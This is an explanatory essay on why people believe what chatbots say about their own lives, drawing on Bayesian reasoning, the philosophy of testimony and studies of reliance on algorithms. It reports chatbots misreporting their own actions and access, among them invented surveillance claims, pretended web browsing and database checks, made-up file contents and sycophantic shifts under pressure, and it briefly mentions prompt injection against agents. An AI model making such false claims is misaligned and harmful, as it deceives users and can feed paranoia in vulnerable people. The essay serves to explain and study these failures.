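# Why People Believe What Machines Tell Them About Their Own Lives

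## What a chatbot can know about the person using it

In 2025, a chatbot told Adam Hourican, a man in Northern Ireland, that its maker had hired a company to watch him, according to Futurism's account of a BBC investigation. What information could the chatbot have had about that?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to a person's messages in ordinary language. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot Hourican used, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People ask chatbots about tax and recipes, but also about their health, marriages and characters, and the replies often contain statements about the person asking. Psychologists were studying how people take advice from machines well before chatbots became common. One problem in that field is that people sometimes believe a machine more than its access to the facts justifies. Access here means any route by which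 a fact about the user could reach the machine.

### How a chatbot produces a sentence

The core of a chatbot is a language model, a program that calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, given all the text before it. The pieces, known as tokens, are words or parts of words. The model picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the slightly longer text until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of many small steps:

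P(reply | text so far) = P(token 1 | text so far) × P(token 2 | text so far, token 1) × …

The "text so far" contains the user's messages, the chatbot's earlier replies and usually some hidden instructions from the company. The model's only other source of information is its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. Developers first adjust these numbers so that the model gives high probability to whatever comes next in an enormous collection of writing. Later training favours replies that human raters or automatic graders score well.

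A chatbot can calculate how likely a sentence is to come next without any facts about the user. The sentence "there is a van outside your house" gets a high probability if it fits the conversation, such as a thriller or a frightened exchange about surveillance, whether or not there is a van.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can also train a model to guess without meaning to. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so any guess that might be right scores better on average. If the test took off a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points. Kalai and colleagues therefore want test makers to change their scoring. They also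 argue that a model will produce falsehoods wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones. Private facts about a user are close to the worst case, since no pattern in the training text separates people with a van outside from people without one.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes an exchange from October 2024 in which someone asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user objected that it had no real-time access, the model apologised and agreed. A company can address this error simply by including the time in the text that the model works from, but that doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes older work by Wiseman and colleagues, whose systems turned data records into prose and sometimes produced fluent sentences that did not match the records.

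### The routes by which a fact can arrive

A chatbot can get information about its user from five sources. The first is its training data, the writing the model learned from. The second is the current conversation, meaning whatever the user has typed, spoken or uploaded so far. The third is stored memory, which is notes or past chats that the company keeps and feeds into later conversations. The fourth is a search tool, which fetches web pages. The fifth is a connected account, such as an email inbox, which lets the program fetch the user's own records.

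| Route | A personal claim it can support | A personal claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | To a known novelist who gives her name: "Your second book came out in 2015" | "Your publisher is about to drop you" |
| Current conversation | "You have mentioned your sister four times today" | "Your sister resents you" |
| Stored memory | "In March you wrote that you were changing jobs" | "Your old boss is still angry about it" |
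| Web search | "Your employer announced layoffs this week" | "Your manager has already picked you" |
| Connected accounts | "Your internet bill went up by $12" | "They raised it because you complained" |

The right-hand column is mostly about other people's minds and things nobody has published or sent to the user. More access does not help a chatbot much with either.

Microsoft tells users that its Copilot assistant works only with content their account already has permission to view. A connected inbox therefore gives the assistant the user's own mail, but not mail about the user that their employer, neighbour or chatbot company sends to other people. OpenAI says that if a user connects Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Drive to ChatGPT and has memory switched on, information from those accounts may help to personalise replies. A chatbot could then mention a dental appointment that the user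 never typed, which might feel uncanny even though the appointment was in their connected calendar.

Chatbots' access to personal information grew considerably in late 2026 with the spread of personal agents, programs that carry out tasks independently through a person's accounts. OpenAI launched its agents, named Dots, that September and extended them to a cheaper subscription on 2 December. Dots keep working after the user closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*) and can sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less.

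If a chatbot in 2023 told someone that their internet bill had gone up, and the bill wasn't in the conversation, it was guessing. An agent with the right account open may well have the figure, and the user can check the same bill. Some of the information available to an agent even bears on whether the user is being watched. For example, an agent that reads email could correctly report a security alert about a login from an unfamiliar city, but it could not know who logged in or why unless that information was in a message.

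A chatbot can also read a document without knowing whether it is true, since an email from a swindler arrives by the same route as one from a bank. OpenAI warns that agents with access to accounts are exposed to "prompt injection", in which somebody plants instructions in material the agent will process, such as a web page.

### Four kinds of statement

In an invented example, a user complains of headaches and a chatbot replies, "You've had headaches since you moved in. Carbon monoxide causes headaches. Your boiler is leaking, and I have checked the sensor readings." The claims in this reply need to be examined separately, even though together they sound like one piece of advice.

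The link between carbon monoxide and headaches is general knowledge that training data covers well and the user can confirm in any reference work. But the chatbot infers from what the user said that the headaches began with the move, and the user can judge this better because they have the original evidence. Such inferences can still be good. For example, a chatbot can notice that somebody has written about the same quarrel every night for a week, which that person may be too tired to notice.

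The claim that the boiler is leaking concerns an outside fact. If the machine receives no information about the boiler, this is an unverifiable claim, which is a statement about the user's situation that the machine cannot confirm or refute. The user may still be able to check it, and should if it is about a boiler. How much the machine's statement adds to the evidence is a matter of probability.

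The sensor readings belong to the last kind, claims about what the chatbot itself can access. These are the most troublesome because they give the user a reason to believe the other claims. Hourican's chatbot also claimed to have accessed xAI's meeting logs, according to the BBC's text as reposted by Hiru News, but none of the five routes gives a consumer chatbot access to its maker's private meetings.

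A chatbot's claim about events outside the conversation can seem more believable when it resembles something generally known. For example, chatbot companies can look at conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's August 2025 announcement that it would pass some chats to human reviewers when a user showed a risk of physical harm. A chatbot can therefore reasonably say "The company may review this chat", and that can make an unfounded claim such as "The staff discussed you on Tuesday" sound plausible.

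Chatbots sometimes claim access that they lack. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines logs from a free chat service that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The service had no memory and couldn't browse the web, open files or run programs, so any claim to have done these things was false. In 450 conversations about programming, users made requests that assumed an ability the service lacked. Only 30.7% of those conversations contained an explicit refusal that the researchers' word search could detect. In others, the chatbot summarised a linked page it had never opened, or confirmed that it had set a reminder for a phone call in two days' time.

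Refusals were much more common for images and other non-text output (62.9%) than for web pages (25.3%). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a text-only program can easily fake a summary but not a picture. Their sampling method probably inflated the figure for images, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that chatbots may also make up statements about a user's surroundings, which are easy to fake.

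Those models are old, but the problem has persisted, at least in development. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, the model it chose for its Dots agent, is much better in this respect.

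There is no usable rate for how often chatbots overstate what they can access or do in conversations that went badly wrong. Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used a language model to label messages in which the chatbot implied "access, actions, or commitments it cannot plausibly have". Human reviewers checked a sample of 20 messages and upheld only 5 of the 14 that the model had given this label. The behaviour is real, but these labels are too unreliable to show how often it occurs.

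Asking a chatbot whether it really has access is not a reliable way to find out. In the Tokyo case, the model retracted its claim when the user pressed it. In one of the programming conversations, the chatbot at first correctly denied having access to a log file, but invented the file's contents after the user kept asking. In both cases the answer moved toward what the user was pushing for, a tendency related to what researchers call sycophancy. Companies often list the available tools in the hidden instructions, which gives the model some basis for describing its access. The settings page, or a visible record of the file it opened, is still better evidence than the chatbot's own description.

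Such visible evidence is rare in ordinary use. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers that users had replied to. Of these, 31.9% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the logs do not include every source that users would have seen on screen.

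### Authority, trust and reliance

Here, a source has authority when people believe a statement because it came from that source. The source earns that authority through access to the facts and a record of being right about them. Its authority is unearned to the extent that people believe it more than its access and record justify.

A chatbot's access to information and its track record both vary by subject. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) makes a similar point about trust, which philosophers and psychologists treat as specific to a situation or task. The review also distinguishes trust, an attitude of the person, from trustworthiness, a property of what they trust. A year of correct answers to tax questions gives a chatbot considerable authority on tax, but none on who is parked outside.

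Trust is an attitude, and it also differs from reliance, which is whether a person takes the advice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found in interviews and think-aloud sessions that students trusted human teaching staff more than AI but relied on the AI more, largely because asking a person had social drawbacks. A survey question about trust would have been misleading about what those students did. Some philosophers reserve "genuine trust" for relationships in which one can feel betrayed, as *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) explains. On that view, people can only rely on a machine. The plainer distinction between attitude and behaviour is the one that experimenters can measure.

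Their standard measure of reliance is the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice, and makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a woman guesses she spends 20 hours a week on her phone. A chatbot estimates 30, and she changes her answer to 26. Her weight of advice is (26 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it requires numbers, so it does not apply directly to a claim like "you are being watched".

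It also doesn't reveal whether she was right to move. If the true figure is 28 hours, her error shrank from 8 hours to 2. If it is 22, her error grew from 2 hours to 4, and her weight of advice is 0.6 either way. Judging the move takes a benchmark, and there is a simple one for cases where the two sources err independently and neither leans high or low. The weight that gives the smallest squared error on average is

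own error² / (own error² + adviser's error²)

where "error" is the typical size of each one's misses. Suppose her guesses typically miss by 5 hours, and the chatbot, which has only general averages to go on, typically misses by 10. The best weight is then 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. She gave it 0.6, and the difference of 0.4 is unearned authority. If she connects her phone's usage log, the chatbot's typical error drops to almost nothing and the best weight rises to nearly 1, in which case 0.6 was too little.

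## How far a claim nobody can check should change a belief

For a claim that is either true or false, such as "you are being watched", the usual standard for how much a statement should move someone is Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

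where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a neighbour who can see the street would mention a van on 90% of the days when one is there, and on 1% of the days when none is. Her remark then has a ratio of 90. Evidence that would turn up equally often either way has a ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

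A chatbot without any relevant access calculates its reply from the conversation and its parameters. Somebody secretly watching the user affects neither of these, unless the user notices something and types it in. For any given set of messages, therefore,

P(statement | messages, watched) / P(statement | messages, not watched) = 1

People who really are being watched may well be somewhat more likely to send frightened messages. But the user already knew whatever prompted the messages and could take account of it before opening the chat, so the chatbot's reply should not change the user's belief.

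This is true even if the statement is rare. Suppose a chatbot tells only one in a thousand users with similar messages that someone is watching them. If that rate is the same for users who are being watched and users who aren't, the ratio is still 1, even though a user who hears the statement may feel that it must mean something.

A ratio of 1 doesn't make the claim false, either. Someone who has just left a violent partner may have good reason to put the odds at 1 to 10, and those odds should stay the same whether the chatbot agrees or says there is nothing to worry about.

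A sentence that counts for a lot when a neighbour says it can count for nothing when a chatbot produces it. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* considers two people who publish identical texts after different thought processes, and argues that readers should still respond to the texts differently. One reason to do so is that the likelihood ratio depends on how the words were produced.

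### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose, for illustration, that a user starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that somebody is secretly watching him. He believes the chatbot is in a position to know, so he gives its statement that he is being watched a likelihood ratio of 100. The chatbot then repeats the claim twice, and he treats each repetition as a new report.

| | Chance of being watched, using the correct ratio of 1 | Chance of being watched, using a ratio of 100 each time |
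|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| After the first statement | 0.01% | About 1% |
| After the second | 0.01% | 50% |
| After the third | 0.01% | About 99% |

The user has made two mistakes. First, he treats the chatbot as a witness, which raises his belief only to about 1%, a level he might still dismiss. Second, he counts each repetition as new evidence, which accounts for the rest of the increase and would be a mistake even with a real witness. If a neighbour's report deserves a ratio of 100, hearing her say it three times should still leave him at about 1%. Few people multiply odds in their heads, so the table shows how large the errors can be, not how people think.

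Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second opinion adds anything to the first. Let X be the first source's belief in a claim H, and Y the second source's belief in the same claim. The likelihood ratio for both together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The first bracket is the value of X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y comes from a guru's blind follower, who believes whatever the guru believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the follower adds nothing. A less loyal follower also adds nothing if he agrees with the guru 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong, because the two probabilities cancel out. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, the second source must be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, perhaps because she looked for herself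 or examined the first person's reasons critically.

When a chatbot repeats a claim, the second statement almost entirely reflects the first, which is now part of the text from which the model calculates its next reply. This makes repetition likely whether or not the claim is true. Starting a new chat removes that text but doesn't give the model any way to check the claim. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, says that consulting the same chatbot several times, or several chatbots, is little better than consulting one. He recalls two American lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked the legal databases, which it could not consult.

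Goldman's formula also covers cases where the user is the first source and the chatbot the second. In an invented example, a man types that a white van has been parked on his road since Monday and that he doesn't like it. The chatbot replies, "A vehicle stationed near a residence for several days is consistent with a surveillance operation." The reply restates his own observation and suspicion in more official language, which makes it sound like an independent assessment. He had already counted the van when he became worried, so if he also counts the reply, he counts the van twice, and the new wording makes that hard to notice. In a mathematical model, an agreeable chatbot can mislead even an ideally rational user this way. The name of a real security company in the reply would add little support, since the chatbot can draw such names from its training data whether or not the company is involved.

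### When a chatbot does add evidence

A chatbot can help with the same question if the user describes a concrete sign. For example, some phones warn their owner when an unknown tracker, a small tag that people attach to keys or luggage, seems to be travelling with them. The alert is evidence because it depends on a signal from a real tag. The phone's owner may not know how strong that evidence is, but a chatbot may have learned a good deal about it from its training data.

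Suppose, using made-up numbers, that over a month such an alert reaches 60% of people who have a hidden tracker on them and 0.6% of everyone else, because of, say, borrowed keys or another passenger's suitcase. The alert's ratio is 100, so it raises odds of 1:10,000 to 1:100. This time about 1% is the right answer, which is easily enough to justify searching the car. Finding a tag hidden under the wheel arch would raise the odds much further.

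The chatbot contributes an estimate of how strongly the alert suggests tracking. If it then says "someone may be tracking you", the user shouldn't multiply the odds by 100 again. The estimate is still valuable, and the user can compare it with the phone maker's guidance. The reply also depends on the facts the user describes, since describing a low-battery warning would presumably have produced a different one.

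A chatbot can also help someone use evidence they already have. It might link two details from the man's messages, that the van is there only on weekdays and that there are builders next door. An ideal reasoner would have made the connection without help, but worried people often don't. This reply should make him less suspicious.

### Whether listeners may believe what they are told

These calculations show what someone should believe if they understand how the chatbot's statement came about. Many users don't, and philosophers have long disagreed about what listeners may believe when they know little about the speaker. They call this subject testimony, which includes both courtroom evidence and a stranger's directions.

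Tyler Burge and C. A. J. Coady hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. One argument for this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, is that nobody has the time or resources to confirm most of what they have learned about history, medicine or biology. If people needed proof that testimony is reliable before they could trust it, they would have little right to those beliefs.

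Burge also argues from the nature of reason that intelligible speech is a sign of truth, although other evidence can override it. Graham (2016) sets out the argument in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and rational beings form mostly true beliefs and, in Burge's view, would not make assertions on matters outside their competence. Burge knows that lying can be rational, but he holds that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of personal interest, so a listener may presume sincerity until something suggests otherwise. Graham accepts that listeners have a right to believe what they are told but doubts that reason alone can establish it, because having a function does not guarantee performing it reliably. A rabbit's alarm response exists to detect danger, yet it may go off mostly when there is none.

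Burge's argument fails for a chatbot that talks about a user's surroundings. People dispute whether language models are rational in some sense, but the argument also requires a source that makes no claims about matters it has no information on. Developers can train a model to guess instead, as Kalai and colleagues showed with tests that reward guessing.

Some users who believe a chatbot may still be reasonable by Burge's standards. As Graham explains, Burge thinks a listener keeps the right to believe in abnormal conditions as long as they have no sign that anything is abnormal. A newcomer who has never heard that chatbots make things up might therefore keep that right for a while.

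One of Goldman's examples shows how listeners could lose their entitlement to believe a speaker. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. You seem entitled to believe them. Then you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Learning that a chatbot has no access to the street outside is much like seeing the blindfold, and even Burge's principle no longer supports its claims about the street.

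Elizabeth Fricker sets a stricter standard in *Against Gullibility*. She rejects the general right to trust an arbitrary speaker and argues that an adult needs positive reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Philosophers also use a case from Jennifer Lackey against views like Burge's. Someone finds a notebook dropped by aliens that appears to be in English and seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be rash.

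Chatbot users are usually in a better position than the finder of the notebook, since they have seen plenty of good answers. But those answers were on other subjects. Fricker's standard therefore rules out the newcomer's belief from the start, while Burge's may allow it until the newcomer learns how the machine works.

Fricker's standard has problems too. It seems to forbid a traveller in an unfamiliar country from believing a stranger's directions to the hotel. It also requires people to monitor speakers for trustworthiness, and Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from the psychology of lie detection that such monitoring does no better than blind trust. This is a serious objection to relying on impressions of sincerity, but it has less force for chatbots, where it matters more what information the program receives, and users can often check that on a settings page.

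On both views, a user who knows that the chatbot has no access to the facts is wrong to believe it. The two views differ mainly on whether the newcomer is to blame for believing it. The chatbot has not earned its authority in either case, but the newcomer may not have been foolish to trust it.

### When another's judgment may replace one's own

Linda Zagzebski goes further than Burge when the speaker has real authority on a subject. She argues that when an authority tells me something, their word replaces my other reasons for and against believing it. Critics including Lackey object that this would justify believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. They prefer to treat an authority's word as a very strong reason, to be weighed with the rest.

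Under Bayes' rule, replacing your own reasons means discarding your old odds, which is safe only if the authority has already taken account of everything behind them. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, includes this condition in his definition of complete deference. Treating an adviser as a guru roughly means believing what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence. The man with the van outside may have watched a plumber carry pipes from it into the house next door. If he hasn't told the chatbot about the plumber, even complete deference to it does not require him to accept its theory.

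The condition is easier to meet for general knowledge, such as the symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning, where deferring to a chatbot could be sensible.

### Machines as speakers

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine's output is testimony at all. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, say that it isn't, because asserting something is an act that somebody must answer for, and nobody can hold a machine to account. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits products of human testimony without the standing of someone who testifies. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than details such as who said something or what later counted against it. If that is right, a model could easily reproduce the style of a surveillance report without whatever made real reports worth believing.

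Others want to keep the word "testimony" in some form. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends a "technological testimony" that is not modeled on human speakers. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* proposes treating AIs as if they were human testifiers, but only as a model for answering particular questions.

Whether a machine counts as a testifier matters less to whether we should believe it than this debate might suggest. A thermometer makes no assertions and can't be held responsible for its readings, but they are good evidence because they change with the temperature. A machine's output could likewise be worth believing if it varied with the facts, even if the machine failed every test for being a testifier.

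Burge himself extended default trust to one kind of machine output. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss his treatment of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a computer that checked 1,834 cases. Burge thought that they could believe the print-out by default because the program carried out reasoning they understood. He contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow, and who should be believed only as far as their track record supports. Duede and Davey liken language models to the genius. But a chatbot has no track record on claims about a user's surroundings that nobody can verify, because a track record requires answers that someone has checked.

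Users may try to establish a chatbot's track record by testing it on things they already know. Magnus explains why this works with ordinary sources: it would be a coincidence if a source stopped being reliable exactly where the listener's knowledge ended. He found that the test could fail with ChatGPT in 2023, which answered well on a widely discussed philosophical argument but badly on an obscure thesis related to it. Magnus concludes that a chatbot cannot be an authority on anything, which goes too far for subjects where it has a good record. But his warning applies especially to personal claims. A chatbot can get a user's job, street and sister's name right because the user typed them, and then invent what the sister is planning.

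## Which subjects people defer to machines on

A user who understood where a chatbot's words come from would give no weight to what it says his sister is planning. Researchers have measured how much weight people give to machines, and their results at first seem to conflict. In some experiments, people follow advice more closely when they believe an algorithm produced it, which is called algorithm appreciation. In others they follow it less, which is called algorithm aversion. An algorithm here is any set of steps for calculating an answer, including both a simple average and a chatbot.

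Much of the conflict comes from differences in the subject of the advice, and in whom the algorithm was competing with.

### Estimates and forecasts

The best-known evidence for appreciation comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). Most of its six experiments measured the weight of advice, meaning how far people moved their estimates toward the advice they saw. Everyone on a given task saw the same number, labelled as coming either from people or from an algorithm. Both labels were usually defensible because the number was a calculated average of earlier participants' answers.

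| Task | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecast the chart positions of pop songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how a stranger would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the weight again, with a single person as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

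Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers the materials from the dating experiment and asked them to predict the result, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's. People instead gave the algorithm's advice about 11 points more weight.

The preference for algorithms was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. In one experiment, 403 people estimated an American state's rank by number of airline passengers, and chose in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose a statistical model over another participant, while 66% chose it over themselves. The preference was also weaker among 70 national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts at work. They gave little weight to anybody's advice, and with an algorithm's advice available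 they forecast less accurately than members of the public. The best-known form of aversion to algorithms starts when people see an algorithm make a mistake, which none of these participants had seen.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people where the advice came from. Some received one random participant's guess, and others a figure that an algorithm had calculated from 314 participants' guesses. An average of 314 guesses is so much better than one that people should have adopted it almost entirely, with a weight near 1, but they gave it 0.34. They gave the single guess 0.24, when they should have given it about 0.5.

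People can also give too much weight to poor advisers. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, covers 129 sets of data from experiments of this type, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. They moved 48% of the way when the adviser was described as good, 37% when the description was neutral, and 32% when it suggested a poor adviser. By the formula given earlier, a weight of 32% is best when the adviser's typical error is about one and a half times one's own. If the adviser's error is three times one's own, the best weight is 10%. The true averages may be somewhat lower, since the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias, the tendency of weak results to stay unpublished.

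The average weight people give to advice stays within a fairly narrow range, while the weight advisers deserve ranges from 0 to 1. As a result, people rely too little on good advisers and too much on bad ones. Individuals also differ greatly from these averages. In the first photograph experiment, the weights varied so widely that some participants must have ignored the algorithm while others copied it.

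How far people moved toward an adviser's answer also depended on the subject. When they had no information about the adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts and ratings of services. Most questions about one's own life are of the uncertain kind. The early experiments on machines mostly found that people did not lean heavily on them for such questions, although the results for advice in general suggest that they would.

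### Why personal questions looked like an exception

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) describes an experiment with online advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, the two versions had similar click rates, 1.8% for the human and 1.6% for the algorithm. For dating advice, the rates were 2.1% for the human and only 0.5% for the algorithm.

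Castelo and colleagues attribute the gap to how objective a task seems. People credit machines with logic but not with intuition or feeling, so they expect a machine to do badly wherever they think intuition or feeling matters. How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is presented. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a follow-up on Facebook in which an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice attracted more clicks when it recommended "objective, quantifiable data" for choosing whom to date.

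Another of their experiments, more relevant to chatbots, used an algorithm that predicted the value of a stock index. When the researchers described share prices as driven by feelings and intuition, participants relied on the algorithm relatively little, with a reliance score of 0.22. Among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the score was about 0.4, and describing the task as subjective no longer reduced reliance. Chatbot users hardly need such a description, since they can get a poem or a sympathetic reply within seconds.

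In medicine, researchers found a different reason for reluctance. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use health care, and would pay less for it, if a machine provided it. The paper attributes this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about one's own case. The resistance was stronger in people who considered themselves more unusual. It vanished when the researchers presented the care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the machine only supported a human's decision.

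The condition about other patients may also explain why people welcomed an algorithm's view on romance in one experiment and avoided it in another. Logg's participants were predicting a stranger's tastes, while people who click on a dating advertisement want advice for themselves.

People who are reluctant to accept medical care from a machine may still choose it when it performs better than a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, looked again at three of the medical experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants who read that the machine had a better record than the human preferred the machine. Their average ratings ran from 4.64 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*,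 replied that they had never claimed people always reject automated care. They argued that people count it against a provider that it is a machine, but weigh this along with cost and performance.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task needs no personal tailoring, and otherwise prefer a human. Coders rated every task on both conditions. People leaned towards AI where both conditions held (Cohen's d = 0.27) and towards humans elsewhere (d = 0.50). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

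MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people preferred AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and identifying the period of a painting. They preferred humans for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films, even though machines do both well.

Personal advice from a capable chatbot seems to belong with the skin cancer and film examples, as a task where AI seems capable but people want personal treatment. One analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an effect of −0.36 for such tasks. The theory therefore predicts that people will be reluctant to take a chatbot's advice about their own lives.

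But that prediction rests on old evidence. The supplement's list of articles stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so the AI in these studies was mostly a robot, a scoring system or a sentence in a questionnaire. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants, and found a mild average resistance of −0.21. They argue that resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), a more recent experiment, found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions, including subjective ones.

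### Asking chatbots about one's own life

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of regular language model users ask the models for personal advice. It also puts regular users at up to a tenth of the world's population. Multiplying the two upper limits gives about 160 million people, a rough figure that is probably already out of date. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the polling company Ipsos that nearly one in five Britons turned to AI for such advice. This is a share of all Britons rather than of AI users, so it isn't directly comparable to the 20% figure.

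Most of the researchers on that study work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people, representative of the UK population. Each participant spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used chatbot models. Most discussed a real concern about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Among those who discussed a concern, the researchers also varied the model's instructions about safety, whether it gave specific steps, and whether it received the participant's answers to a questionnaire.

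Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, which suggests that people aren't strongly reluctant to take personal advice from machines. But 59.5% of the hobby group said the same, so many people report acting on even a casual chat. Discussing a personal problem raised the share by about 16 percentage points.

People in the trial were not noticeably more cautious when more depended on the advice, although Castelo and colleagues had found consumers less willing to rely on an algorithm for consequential tasks. More than 60% of participants said they had followed even high-stakes advice. A language model rated the stakes by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggestion was. People who described their problem as very severe followed the advice least often, but 62% of them did follow it. Participants had also read a warning to treat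 the advice with caution.

Access to the questionnaire answers raised the share of followers from 73.6% to 77.7%. This fits the idea that people worry about uniqueness neglect, but the effect is small, probably because any conversation about a personal problem is already tailored to some extent. The user supplies the particulars, and the replies refer to them. Somebody who has spent 20 minutes describing a quarrel has less reason to fear that the machine is treating them as an average case, whether or not the advice depends on the details.

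Following advice about a problem brought no more lasting benefit than a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may simply be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Between 6% and 8% of participants got worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety, with similar rates in every group.

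The trial cannot show whether people defer to a chatbot more than to a person, because nobody in it talked to a human adviser. It also doesn't show overreliance. The researchers screened every reply and replaced the harmful ones (0.09% of the total), so participants received mostly sensible suggestions. And the trial concerned advice on what to do, rather than claims about what is true. A person might accept a chatbot's suggestion to speak to their manager, yet doubt its claim that the manager had already decided to dismiss them.

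A single conversation also represents daily use poorly. About a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported daily use in recent surveys cited in *Tailored to you*. In that study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships. One group used a chatbot with no memory. The second group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

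After the first day, both personalised groups said they were less inclined to take the advice than the group with no personalisation (Cohen's d = 0.35 and 0.41). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a machine they have just met seems to know them. But the chatbot with memory had no memories to use yet, so it differed from the unpersonalised one only in its instructions to personalise. The researchers acknowledge that those instructions may have caused the difference.

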